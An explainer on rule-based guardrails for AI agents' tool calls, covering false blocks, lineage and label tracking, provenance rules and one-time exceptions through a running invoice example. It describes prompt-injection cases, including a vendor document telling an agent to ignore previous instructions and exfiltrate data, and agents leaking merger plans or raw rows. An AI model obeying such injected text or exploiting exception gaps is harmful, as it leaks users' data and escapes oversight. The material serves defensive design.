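# False Blocks and One-Time Exceptions in Rule-Based Guardrails for AI Agents

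## How rule-based guardrails check an agent's tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, which are programs that read files, send email, make payments or run shell commands. The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a request, called a tool call, that gives the tool's name and arguments, such as the address to send an email to. The software around the model then runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads next. A single office task can take dozens of tool calls.

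A rule-based guardrail is a program outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call by fixed rules. It is meant to stop harmful calls, but it also stops some harmless calls that the user's task needed. Many products then let the user allow the blocked call anyway. How much protection remains depends on what that permission covers, which differs a good deal between products.

### Why the check sits outside the model

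Models make mistakes, which is reason enough to check their tool calls, but a more serious reason is prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content the agent reads. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document and email the summary back. The document contains a line telling the reader to ignore previous instructions and send internal data to an outside address. The model receives both the user's request and the document as text, and it may act on either.

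Palumbo and colleagues told an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini not to leak data, but in all five trials it sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker, following injected text that posed as a mandatory compliance audit. When they enforced rules outside the model instead, no data leaked in any of fifteen trials. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, older model, so the five failures are little guide to how often a current model would follow such text. Rules outside the model do not depend on that rate, because the email has to pass the check even when the injected text misleads the model.

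The position of a check outside the model matters. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes CUGA, an IBM agent with controls at five points of a run. Some of the controls only add text to what the model reads, such as a procedure to follow or a warning about a tool, which the model can disregard. Another control filters out bad requests before the agent starts. In the paper's scripted demonstration, this filter stops a request to delete every contact in a customer database but misses a reworded attack, and the agent writes code that would drop a database. A check just before execution catches this code by scanning it for sensitive tools, then pauses the run until a person confirms.

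OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, also recommends placing checks next to the tools, but for a different reason. In OpenAI's development kit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer, so neither covers every custom tool call.

### The invoice task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants it to reconcile supplier invoices and email only summary totals to the external auditor. A vendor note with injected instructions leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then proposes to email to the auditor. The harm isn't visible in the call itself, because the user has allowed email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

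Suppose the user's company guards against this with a rule that forbids emailing any file made from raw invoice rows. Without the injected note, the agent reads the rows, adds them up, writes only the totals to report.csv and proposes the same email to the same auditor, as the user asked. The rule blocks this harmless run along with the harmful one, because the totals also come from the raw rows.

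### One call through the check

When the agent proposes `send_email` with the auditor's address and report.csv, FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, suspends the call before anything is sent. It then gathers the tool name and arguments, the authenticated identity behind the request, and the earlier events that may have influenced the call. If the record of those events is behind, FORGE waits for it to catch up. It then evaluates its rules against these facts. If any rule denies the call, FORGE blocks it, even if other rules allow it. If no rule denies the call and at least one allows it, the call runs. If no rule does either, FORGE applies a default chosen in advance.

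When a guardrail blocks a call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives a message with the reason so that it can try another way. Some systems send the call to a person instead. In OpenAI's version, the run stops and records an interruption while the application collects an approval or a rejection. The same run then resumes from its saved state, even if the reviewer takes a long time to respond. For cybersecurity work, the guide says developers should fail closed, which means blocking a call when the information needed for a decision is missing, in this case because a review times out or the reviewer is unavailable.

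Information can also be missing from the record of the task. The monitor of Hossain and colleagues therefore returns "unknown", instead of "allowed" or "violation", when a file's history is incomplete. In the configuration they tested, the system blocks on both "unknown" and "violation". This is cautious, but it adds blocks caused only by gaps in the log.

According to Palumbo and colleagues, the guarantee that such a check offers holds only if every call that matters passes through the monitor and the facts the monitor uses are accurate. They also leave the content of the rules to whoever writes them, so the monitor will permit something harmful if a rule permits it.

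### Rules on one call and rules on a sequence

The simplest rules look only at the call and its arguments. A company might restrict email to known recipients:

```
before send_email(to, attachment):
    if to not in approved_recipients:
        block
```

Both runs of the invoice task pass this rule, since the auditor is on the list. The company's rule about raw rows needs to know what happened earlier:

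```
before send_email(to, attachment):
    if raw_invoice_rows in lineage(attachment):
        block
```

This is a sequence rule, which evaluates a call based on what happened earlier in the task. A file's lineage is the record of the earlier data it was made from. Hossain and colleagues compute lineage conservatively. When the agent writes a file after reading several inputs, the file inherits the lineage of all of them, whether or not their content ended up in it. The rule therefore treats a file of totals the same as a file of rows.

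Some sequence rules require an earlier step, unlike the invoice rule, which forbids one. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop's customer-service agent that must identify customers before discussing their orders. The rule lets the agent fetch an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and that customer owns the order. If the agent skips the lookup, its call to fetch the order still looks normal by itself.

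Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on 80 scripted violations that can be detected only from the agent's earlier steps. The monitor caught 69 of them with its accumulated record of those steps and 16 with the record switched off. A company that drops its sequence rules because they are a nuisance therefore gives up most of its protection against leaks like the one in the invoice example.

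### Fixed rules and models as judges

A second language model can also judge a proposed call by reading it together with the user's request and deciding whether the call serves that request. This would help in the invoice task, where a model that opened report.csv could tell totals from rows. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that many decisions need this kind of judgment. For example, whether it is safe to delete all temporary files in a project folder depends on how the user works, so a list of forbidden commands can't settle it.

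The main objection, raised in the same paper, is that the judge is a language model like the agent, so text that fools the agent may also fool the judge. Judges also miss violations when there is no attack. In one test by Kamath and colleagues, a customer wanted to return a camera, and the agent disclosed her order details without first checking who she was. The agent was monitored by DynaGuard, a guardrail model that judges compliance with written policies. Across the open-weight models they tested, agents complied with the shop and airline policies 74% of the time under DynaGuard, 82% under AgentSpec, a system of programmed rules, and 100% under their own system, Agent-C. The Agent-C result is less impressive than it looks, because the system is built to refuse any call that breaks its formal rules, and those rules encode the policies that the test measures.

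*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes deployed coding agents that combine reusable permission rules with automated model review. It also cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous. Choosing between fixed rules and model review is partly a choice between kinds of error. The fixed rule blocks the harmless invoice run every time, so its owner can predict the error and plan for it. A model reviewer will probably get that run right, but a well-written vendor note will sometimes cause it to release the rows.

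### False blocks, missed violations and exceptions

The block on the harmless invoice run is a false block because the guardrail stopped a call that the user's task needed and that would have done no harm. The opposite error is a missed violation, a harmful call that the guardrail lets through. The harmful run would be a missed violation if the recipient rule were the only rule in place.

An exception permits a call that a rule would otherwise block. A one-time exception lets a specific email with a specific attachment go out once and leaves the rule in force. A session permission covers a class of calls, such as all email to the auditor, until the session ends. A standing permission covers such a class until someone withdraws it. Session and standing permissions therefore cover calls that nobody has seen yet.

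A user's approval is an exception only when a rule has flagged the agent's action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) distinguishes systems that ask the user after detecting a violation from systems that rely on the user to detect violations. Many product prompts are of the second kind. For example, a product may ask for approval because the agent is trying to send an email, even though no rule has found a problem with it, so a user who clicks "allow" isn't overriding a rule. The two kinds of prompt can look identical on screen, and someone who answers routine prompts all day may not notice when one reports a violation.

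### What a person can choose at the prompt

Wang and colleagues catalogued 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause to ask a person for approval. They compared the prompts on six dimensions: what the person approves (a command, a batch, a whole plan, a file change), how finely the approvals are divided, what triggers the prompt, which answers the person can give (where the systems differ most visibly), how the product limits the number of prompts, and how much it shows about the action.

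| Answers on offer | Effect | Examples from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or deny | Decides this one call | ChatGPT Actions, Manus by default |
| Allow and remember | Covers similar calls for the session or permanently | Claude Code, Copilot CLI |
| Approve, edit or reject | Lets the person change the arguments first | LangChain |
| Tiers set by an administrator | Allow, warn, demand a further check, or deny | Cursor |
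| Approve with comments | Sends corrections back to the agent | Devin, Microsoft Agent Framework |

The remembered choice is the most common in production. It counters approval fatigue, the decline in attention as people answer many permission prompts, but each saved approval expands what the agent may do without asking. Wang and colleagues found only two systems, Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw, with real support for narrowing permissions again.

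Editing is a good response in the harmful invoice run, where the person replaces the attachment with a file of totals. But the guardrail blocks that file too, because under the company's rule it also counts as derived from raw rows. The harmless run needs either an exception or a better rule.

The information in the prompt may matter more than its choice of buttons. Per-command prompts, the most common kind in production, mostly show the raw command on a single line. For the invoice task, that line would contain the email tool, the auditor's address and report.csv, and it would be identical in both runs.

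Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, most of them from research papers, and sorted them by how users state a permission, how the system turns it into an internal policy, and how it enforces that policy. Twelve enforce the policy without relying on a model's judgment. Several let users choose "always", "once" or "never", as mobile phones do. Systems that look alike can still treat a user's answer differently. IsolateGPT and GAAP store the decision as a policy change and apply it to later requests, while PRUDENTIA asks again on every query. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two others learn from users' choices but provide no way to undo what they learned.

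In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval before every action that fell under a permission and offered no way to approve in advance. Its agent mode, which drives a remote browser, had no permission settings. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an optional model reviewer that was off by default and applied to every tool in the session once switched on. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each tool. With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, and the logged request was marked as not requiring approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.

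That finding is hard to reconcile with the claim by Wang and colleagues that no deployed system relies on a model alone to decide whether an action is safe. Wang and colleagues used public documentation, while Michael and Roesner watched the products run, so Michael and Roesner are the better guide to what a given button did that summer. Both studies describe closed products at one point in time, and those products change quickly.

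Even a permission limited to one session could remain in effect after the user left that session. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, did not carry a folder permission into new sessions, but it kept old sessions in its history, and the permission still applied when a user reopened one. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke the permission permanently inside the app. They found that users could do so only through the operating system, where possible, or by uninstalling the app.

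## Theory: why rules about sequences block harmless work

A sequence rule depends on a record of the task so far. The record lists the tools that ran, the files that went into other files and the labels on the data, but it omits much else, such as whether report.csv holds totals or rows. Whoever writes the rule has to describe the harm using only what the record contains, so the rule also blocks every harmless run that fits the description.

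### Rules that match tool names

The crudest sequence rule for the invoice task would forbid `send_email` at any point after `read_invoices`. It would block both the email with the totals and a message telling the auditor that the report will be a day late. Palumbo and colleagues use email to show why a tool's name is not enough to judge whether a call is safe. A `send_email` call that depends only on a public document is harmless, while one that depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file may be a leak.

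Matching tool names can also miss harm. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail of the same name and a test tool, `share_legal_packet`, that reads a confidential ledger and emails it out of the company in a single call. A rule that looks for a read followed by a send never matches this tool, because there is no separate read. The guardrail instead uses a declaration of what each tool's result will contain and checks the call as if that data had already arrived.

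A rule can also be broader than the policy its author had in mind. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's written policy into formal rules five times, then ran each version on fifteen simulated customer conversations. Eight of the 75 runs failed, seven of them because the rules blocked a legitimate cancellation in the same test case. The main mistake was to require a reason such as illness for every cancellation. Under the written policy, the reason matters only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The check on the translation missed this because all three attempted cancellations in its recorded conversations broke the policy, so even a rule that blocked every cancellation would have passed.

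The company's invoice rule is too broad in the same way. It checks whether data came from the raw rows because that is easier to check than the limit the user set.

### Lineage that keeps every input

Suppose the agent reads the raw rows and then writes a two-line covering note to the auditor, with no figures in it. The tracker that Hossain and colleagues built still puts the raw rows in the note's lineage. In symbols, the lineage L of a file z′ written after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ must satisfy:

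```
L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)
```

This caution keeps a sensitive input from dropping out of the record unnoticed, and it catches real leaks. When Hossain and colleagues removed the lineage links, their monitor caught 48 of the 80 scripted sequence violations, down from 69.

FORGE, the monitor by Palumbo and colleagues, also treats each message from the model as dependent on the whole conversation the model had in front of it. This can create unnecessary links and cause extra blocking, but if a link were missing, the monitor would check the rules against only part of the task. *SPA* (2026) applies the same principle to labels, so each step's result carries the combined restrictions of all its inputs and of the context in which the step ran.

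An analyst can read an ordinary program's code to see which inputs reach which output, but cannot do this with a language model. DAPLab's *Information Flow Control* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, points out that any piece of a model's input can influence any piece of its output, so restrictions spread to nearly everything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that how to track labels through language models is an open problem, and that for now a system can only assume that an output carries the labels of all its inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents a system called FIDES, makes this assumption and acknowledges that it may be overly conservative.

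Better tracking would stop the rule from blocking the covering note, since nothing from the rows reached it. The rule would still falsely block the file of totals, which is correctly tracked as coming from the rows, because it treats everything derived from them as equally sensitive.

### Labels that can only tighten

The invoice rule checks the lineage of one file. Many systems instead keep a label on the agent's whole session, because anything the model has read may affect what it writes next. In APPA, a label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is a trust level, for example "suspicious" or the higher level "trusted". When the agent reads something new, APPA combines the new label with the session's label:

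```
(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))
```

A person may read the combined data only if they may read both parts, and the combination is only as trustworthy as its less trustworthy part.

Suppose the readers are Ana (the user), Ben (her manager), and Dana (the external auditor). The session starts with the label ({Ana, Ben, Dana}, trusted). In this harmless run, the agent reads three things before it writes the totals, including a supplier email with no hidden instructions.

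| The agent reads | Label of that data | Session label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The audit timetable | {Ana, Ben, Dana}, trusted | {Ana, Ben, Dana}, trusted |
| A supplier's email | {Ana, Ben, Dana}, suspicious | {Ana, Ben, Dana}, suspicious |
| The raw invoice rows | {Ana, Ben}, trusted | {Ana, Ben}, suspicious |

APPA allows an email to Dana only if she is in R. After the third read she isn't, so APPA blocks the email, whatever it contains. If the company also requires a trusted session for outgoing email, the call fails that test too, because the supplier's email made the session untrusted.

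Kravchenko and colleagues prove that the final label is the starting label combined with the labels of everything the agent has read, so reading the rows first would produce the same final label. However, the order changes which calls are allowed along the way. If readership is the only requirement, an agent can tell Dana about a delay before opening the rows but not afterwards.

They also show that with |U| people and |T| trust levels, the label can tighten at most |U| + |T| − 1 times, because each time it tightens, it loses at least one reader or drops to a lower trust level. In Ana's session, the limit is four. The agent can keep reading after that, but it doesn't regain any permissions.

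### Blocks that further work can clear

Part (i) of Theorem 5 in *APPA* proves that no sequence of further reads can clear a label-based block caused by an excluded recipient or by too low a trust level. A person who can't send a document often looks for more information, such as proof that the recipient is entitled to it, but reading that proof would not lift such a block.

Further reads can't lift the block. Let (R, t) be the label at the time of the block and (R′, t′) the label after any number of further reads. Each read can only intersect the set of readers and take the lower trust level, so R′ ⊆ R and t′ ≤ t. Therefore, if Dana is not in R, she can't be in R′, and if t is below the required level, so is t′. Reading even a signed letter that entitles Dana to the totals doesn't help, because APPA combines the letter's label with the session's label and never acts on the letter's contents.

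The theorem assumes that the call's requirements are fixed. An administrator could give Dana access to the raw rows, but the model does not cover that change. Within APPA, the email can be sent only with a permission for that one call, or after a trusted program converts or relabels the data.

APPA's rules about events check a log of the effects of successful calls. The condition prior(k) requires effect k to be in the log, and no_prior(k) requires it to be absent. Entries are never removed, so when prior(k) fails, the agent can often satisfy it by making a call that produces k. Once k is in the log, however, nothing the agent does can satisfy no_prior(k).

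Suppose the company requires a release ticket before any email to the auditor. If the agent forgets the ticket, the guardrail blocks the email. The agent then files the ticket, and its second attempt succeeds. Palumbo and colleagues saw this pattern in a drug-safety system whose agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying a government database. FORGE blocked 40 queries across 15 trials. The agents obtained approval and tried again, and all 15 trials ended with the correct answer.

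Suppose the company allows only one report per audit. The agent sends a report with a typing error, and the guardrail blocks the corrected version for the rest of the task unless someone with the authority to waive the rule steps in. Rules about the sequence of steps can cause the same problem. In the online-shop tests that Palumbo and colleagues ran, one rule locks an order once the agent has changed its items, so the agent cannot correct the delivery address afterwards. When they ran the tests without enforcement, agents made this address change in a later turn three times. All three runs ended with the shop's database in exactly the state that the benchmark counts as correct, so by that measure, blocking the change would have prevented no harm.

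### Unlabelled tools and missing records

Someone has to supply the labels, and in a company with hundreds of tools, some tools will be unlabelled. Suppose Ana's agent converts the totals into euros with an unlabelled currency tool. APPA records the result as "unknown", which is not on the scale between suspicious and trusted, and the agent can keep working with it. When a call such as the email to Dana depends on the missing label, APPA looks for a registered procedure, called a cast, that can assign one. If there is no such cast, or it fails, APPA blocks the call.

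*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) suggests a simpler treatment for unlabelled documents, which is to give them the most restrictive label from the start. The email fails either way, but in APPA a cast can still fill in the label later, whereas a session that has taken on the most restrictive label can't return to a less restrictive one.

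Kravchenko and colleagues prove that this gradual approach is safe if every cast returns a label at least as strict as the true one. Any call that passes with some tools unlabelled would then also pass with all of them labelled, so unfinished labelling causes extra blocks but no extra leaks. The guarantee no longer holds if a cast returns a label that is too loose.

Gaps in the record of the task are less predictable. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the record and kept blocking on "unknown" verdicts, the share of harmless tasks completed fell from at least 83% with complete records to 76.7%.

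FORGE treats a fact that is missing from the record as false, so the effect of a gap depends on how the rule is written. If a rule requires an approval and the record of that approval is lost, FORGE blocks a harmless call. But if a rule forbids emailing anything derived from the raw rows and the link to those rows is lost, FORGE allows an email that leaks data.

Something similar can happen in APPA when a tool call succeeds but the connection drops before the tool reports success. The log then has no entry for the call. A rule that requires a release ticket blocks the email even though the ticket exists, and a rule that allows one report per audit lets a second one through. Kravchenko and colleagues warn about the second case and advise developers to reconcile the log with what happened, or to give each operation a unique key so that it can't run twice.

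### How false blocks add up over a task

Let f be the chance that a guardrail falsely blocks any one call. If the calls are independent, a task of n calls avoids every false block with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is:

```
1 − (1 − f)ⁿ
```

If the false-block rate per call, f, is 1% and errors are independent, a harmless task of 50 calls has about a 39% chance of being blocked at least once. Lowering that chance to 5% would require an f of about 0.1%. A guardrail that is rarely wrong on a single call can therefore interrupt a large share of long tasks.

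The calculation assumes that each call is blocked independently, but session labels make later blocks depend on earlier calls. Once Ana's agent has read the raw rows, APPA blocks every later email to Dana. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent fetches a customer's support ticket and its session becomes readable only inside the company. If the agent accepts that restriction, it can no longer file a public bug report in the same session without a separate permission.

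Suppose an agent runs twenty tasks of 50 calls each. In one task, an early read causes the guardrail to falsely block ten later emails, while the other nineteen run without a block. The false block rate is again 1% (ten of 1,000 calls), but the guardrail has interrupted only 5% of the tasks, far below the 39% that the formula gives.

The one interrupted task is much harder to finish, though. If errors were independent, a second attempt at a blocked call would succeed 99% of the time, but with a tightened label it fails for the same reason as the first. The blocks also recur across tasks, so an office that reconciles its invoices every month gets the same false block every month. Task completion, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes, is therefore a better measure of how much work gets done than a rate per call.

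### Dropping inputs that did not matter

The covering note carries the label of the raw rows even though it contains nothing from them. Researchers call this gradual build-up of restrictions "label creep". Siddiqui and colleagues try to reverse it by keeping only the labels of inputs that mattered to the output.

Their method starts with the output y that the model wrote from a prompt x and a full set of documents C. It then removes the documents that carry the stricter labels, which leaves a smaller set C′, and tests how well the model could still have produced y:

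```
U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ
```

U measures how well the model predicts the text y from the documents (formally, it is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text). If removing documents lowers U by no more than the tolerance λ, the method treats them as unimportant and moves to the looser label. For the covering note, it would remove the raw rows, and because the timetable and the supplier's email predict the note about as well on their own, it would allow Dana to read the note.

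This test can be wrong. Suppose the agent had named the largest supplier in the note, using a name from the rows. The rest of the note would still be easy to predict without the rows, so the test might pass. A system that then removed the label would send Dana a fact she isn't allowed to see.

Siddiqui and colleagues prevent this by running the model again on the smaller set of documents and releasing only the new output. The supplier's name can't appear in the new note, because the model no longer has the rows. This guarantee holds even if the influence test is wrong or an attacker has manipulated its result, provided that the original labels are correct. A wrong result may instead make the new output worse by leaving out something the task needed.

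In tests on questions about pairs of news articles, one reliable and one not, the method used a small Llama 2 model and found the correct looser label in about 57% of the cases where one existed. Among the answers whose label it loosened, it had dropped a needed article in about 23%. In a smaller test with 40 agent conversations, it loosened the label in at least 17 of the 20 cases where that was right. When the answer needed the untrusted source, a score for overlap with the correct answer fell by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Llama 2 models date from 2023, so the error rates may not carry over to current models, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

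The method needs extra model calls, and their number can grow quickly when there are many labels. An attacker can also plant distracting text that keeps the system from finding a looser label, which defeats the method's purpose but doesn't make it unsafe. *GIF* (2026) measures influence more finely. It slightly disturbs the model's internal representation of each stretch of input and records how far the likely output shifts, so that a system can act only on influences above a cut-off. The risk is that a real dependency below the cut-off goes unchecked.

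None of this helps with the file of totals. The model can't work out the totals without the raw rows, so the influence test correctly keeps the strict label. Releasing the totals requires declassification, a deliberate decision to treat restricted data as releasable. A company might approve a small program that adds up the rows and returns only the totals.

### Narrowing the ban with provenance rules

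Another way to reduce false blocks is to write narrower rules without changing the tracking. Palumbo and colleagues start with a rule against what they call toxic flows. The rule blocks an email only when the email goes to an outside recipient and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. In the invoice task, this rule lets the agent send the totals if it has read only the company's own files, but blocks them if it has also read a supplier's email, even a harmless one.

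FIDES has a broader rule that forbids any consequential call once the session contains untrusted content, and another that keeps confidential data from recipients not cleared for it. Palumbo and colleagues compared this policy with rules of their own that look at where each argument of a call came from, which is its provenance. Their main rule for outgoing data amounts to this:

```
before send(destination, content):
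    if session_contains_untrusted_data
       and destination not in user_request
       and destination not in trusted_records:
        block
```

The rule lets the agent write to Dana after reading the supplier's email if Ana gave Dana's address in her request or a trusted record contains it. An address that appears only in the supplier's email doesn't qualify. If the destination field is empty, another rule blocks the call because there is no address to check.

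Other rules cover what the call does and what it acts on. The operator assigns each consequential tool to a class such as deletion or cancellation, and the user's own request must ask for that class of effect. The target usually has to come from the user or from records that the operator maintains. Users often describe a target without naming it, as in "delete the largest file". Here, the guardrail finds the largest file in the file listing and allows the deletion only if the agent chose the same one.

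That check needed a further restriction because, after the agent deletes the largest file, a new listing has a new largest file, and the agent could keep deleting. The guardrail therefore blocks a deletion unless the file is the largest in every listing from the session. This restriction can also cause a false block, for example if a colleague saves a bigger file between two listings.

In tests with GPT-4o, an older model, agents finished 62.5% of harmless tasks under the narrower provenance rules and 33.2% under the FIDES policy, with similar protection against attacks. In a few runs under the provenance rules, an injected instruction still led the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the dates the user had asked for. The user had wanted the best-rated hotel within a price limit, but the rules couldn't check either condition, so they allowed the booking.

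The invoice task exposes a similar gap. Ana asked for an email to Dana, so the destination and the kind of action both pass. But these checks don't cover the attachment's contents, so they would allow the raw rows as well as the totals. The company could add its lineage rule, but that would bring back the false block on the totals.

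## Theory: what a one-time exception changes

While the company keeps its rule about raw rows, Ana's agent can't send Dana the file of totals unless someone makes an exception. That exception can range from allowing one email to switching the rule off. The buttons for these two options may look alike, but allowing one email leaves much more protection in place.

### Five properties of an exception

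An exception's effect on a rule depends on five properties: what it covers, how long it lasts, who may grant it, what that person sees, and what state it leaves behind.

An exception can cover anything from one call with fixed arguments to everything the rule would have blocked. An exception for "Send report.csv to Dana" still lets the agent send different contents if it can rewrite report.csv before the email goes out. An exact exception also fixes the file's contents, usually by recording a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes when the contents change.

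An exception may expire after one call, at a set time, when the session ends, or never. Even an exception for one call needs a time limit, because otherwise an unused permission stays available after people have forgotten it.

Ana can approve an email that she asked for, but it is less clear whether she may decide what an outside auditor learns about the company's invoices. The company can settle this in advance with a mandate, which limits the exceptions a given person or program may grant. Without a mandate, whoever is using the agent at the time makes the decision.

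What the granter sees also matters, since a prompt that shows only the raw command doesn't reveal whether report.csv holds totals or rows.

After a one-time exception, the system may be unchanged, or it may hold a saved permission, a new label or a disabled rule. This leftover state affects later calls that nobody has reviewed. For example, a web browser keeps such state when it remembers a user's decision to ignore a warning.

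Elastic, a software company, similarly recommends that approval steps in automated responses to security incidents tie each approval to the evidence the reviewer saw, an exact action and target, the reviewer's identity, a deadline, and a record of what ran. It warns that approving a request that omits the target can authorize far more than the reviewer intended.

### Four ways to let the email through

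Suppose the rule has blocked the harmless email, with the totals attached. Four different exceptions would let it through:

- Someone allows this exact call once.
- Someone allows any email to Dana for the rest of the session.
- Someone switches the rule off.
- Someone marks the file of totals as releasable.

After the email goes out, the agent proposes three more: the same file to Dana again, a file of raw rows to Dana, and the totals to a new supplier. The supplier is an approved recipient, so only the rule about raw rows could stop any of these emails.

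| Exception | Totals to Dana again | Raw rows to Dana | Totals to a new supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| This exact call, once | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Any email to Dana this session | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| Rule switched off | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| File marked as releasable | Passes | Blocked | Passes |

The one-time exception leaves the rule as strict as before, so if Dana deletes the first email by accident, the rule falsely blocks the second copy and someone has to approve the email again.

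The session permission avoids the repeat prompt but also lets the raw rows through. Ana may have granted it after checking a harmless file. If a supplier's email with hidden instructions arrives an hour later, the permission covers the harmful call too. A session can also last longer than the user expects, as Michael and Roesner found when they reopened old sessions in Claude Cowork.

Switching the rule off gives the same result for Dana but removes the protection for every other recipient until someone remembers to switch the rule back on.

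Marking the file as releasable leaves the raw rows blocked, because they are in a different file. It lets the totals go to the supplier only because "releasable" here means releasable to anyone. A label that adds only Dana to the file's readers would block the supplier and still let her receive a second copy. Such a label suits a report that goes to the same auditor every month better than a one-time exception or a session permission.

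However, the label has to follow the file's contents. If it is attached to the filename report.csv, the agent can overwrite the totals with raw rows and keep the permission. Relabelling the file may also not be enough in a system that labels the whole session, because the agent has still read the rows and could put them in the body of the email.

### APPA's call-scoped ruling

APPA, the guardrail by Kravchenko and colleagues, handles exceptions through authorities. An authority is a person, a fixed rule or a second language model that the company has registered to decide on blocked calls. Its decision is called a ruling. Each authority has a mandate that limits which recipients it may approve, how low a trust level it may accept, and which rules about past events it may waive.

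When Ana's agent proposes the email to Dana, the process runs as follows:

1. The monitor writes out the complete call, with the recipient and the attachment. The model supplies the arguments but can't change the call after this point.
2. The monitor lists every requirement that the call fails.
3. It collects a ruling for each failed requirement and checks that the ruling is within the authority's mandate.
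4. It records the rulings and dispatches the call in a single step, which uses the rulings up.

Suppose Ben's mandate lets him approve Dana as a recipient of finance files. His ruling is enough if the only problem is that she isn't in the reader set. If the company also requires a trusted session for outgoing email, the supplier's message has caused a second failure, which Ben's mandate doesn't cover. The email then stays blocked until an authority whose mandate covers the session requirement approves an exception to it too.

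In Theorem 6, Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a call that fails a recipient or trust requirement can go out only if it uses up rulings made for that exact call. They also prove that a ruling does not change the session's label or the log of past effects, and does not permit later calls.

The proof relies on the fact that labels can only become more restrictive. The ruling doesn't change the session's label, and the result of the excepted call can't add Dana to that label's readers. The next email to her therefore fails the same check and needs a new ruling. No earlier ruling is left to allow it, because the monitor creates and uses up each one within the same step.

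Corollary 7 extends this to an agent under an attacker's control. Text from the model can't be used to forge a ruling, widen a mandate or alter the call that the monitor has written out. An attacker who controls everything the model reads can get a non-compliant call through only if, for each requirement the call fails, some mandate allows an authority to approve it. The authority may still refuse.

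A company can therefore find the worst case for exceptions by reading its mandates, without estimating how easily the model is fooled. If Ben may approve only Dana as a recipient, no exception from him can allow the rows to go to a stranger. The corollary gives little protection if he may approve anyone, and it doesn't cover harmful calls that break no rule, because those need no exception.

Rulings don't pass between an agent and the separate branches it starts to do part of the work. APPA cancels any pending rulings when a branch starts. If the branch returns restricted data and a later email fails because of that data, the email needs its own ruling.

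### What a correct ruling doesn't prevent

A one-time exception limits how many calls go through, but it can't take back what a call has already released. Once Dana has a file, she can keep it or forward it. For the raw invoice rows, one email may cause all the harm, so expiry and single use don't help if the first approval was a mistake.

Such mistakes will happen. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that models acting as authorities may err, and the same is true of people. The mandate and the restriction to one call limit the effects of a mistake but don't make it less likely.

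An excepted call can also change what the agent may do next. The ruling leaves APPA's record of past effects unchanged, but a successful call adds to it. Suppose the company lets the agent close the monthly accounts only after a report has gone to the auditor. If Ben approves an email with the wrong attachment, the log still records a report, and the agent can now close the accounts. Kravchenko and colleagues regard this as a legitimate consequence of running the tool. Whoever wrote the later rule may not have expected an exception to satisfy it.

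The opposite can happen too, since an excepted email uses up the allowance under a rule that permits one report per audit.

Theorem 6 does not limit the number of rulings. An agent could ask to send Dana the total for one supplier, then the total for the next, until she has most of the breakdown the rule was meant to protect. Each request may look reasonable to Ben. Only a rule or mandate that accounts for earlier releases would catch the combination.

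### When the approved action changes

APPA's single step covers its own log and the dispatch of the call, but not the outside service that carries out the call. Other systems leave a longer gap between approval and execution. If a person approves an action in the morning and the agent executes it in the afternoon, the file, the recipient or the approval itself may have changed by then.

This has been a problem in practice. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) identified 17 security advisories in which agent products executed actions that their approvals did not cover or no longer covered. The flaws have since been fixed. We can't estimate how common the problem is from these advisories, because 13 of them concern a single product.

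Slides from UT Austin show a basic defence. The approval record holds a hash of the intended action, an expiry time 15 minutes away, and a nonce (a random value the system accepts only once). Just before execution, the program recomputes the hash and rechecks the facts the reviewer relied on, such as the file's contents and the list of recipients. If anything differs, it stops and prepares a new request.

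Santos-Grueiro proposes a more general condition called commit-time authorization. It applies at the moment an action takes permanent effect, which for Ana's email is when the mail service accepts it. At that moment, one complete justification must meet all of these conditions:

- The approval is still in force and covers this exact action.
- The facts behind the approval still hold, for example that report.csv is the version Ben saw.
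- Any step that had to finish first has finished.
- The request that the service is about to carry out matches the approved action.
- Nobody has cancelled or replaced the run that produced the request.

The service has to check these conditions and make the change in one indivisible step. If it checks first and acts a moment later, someone can withdraw the approval in between.

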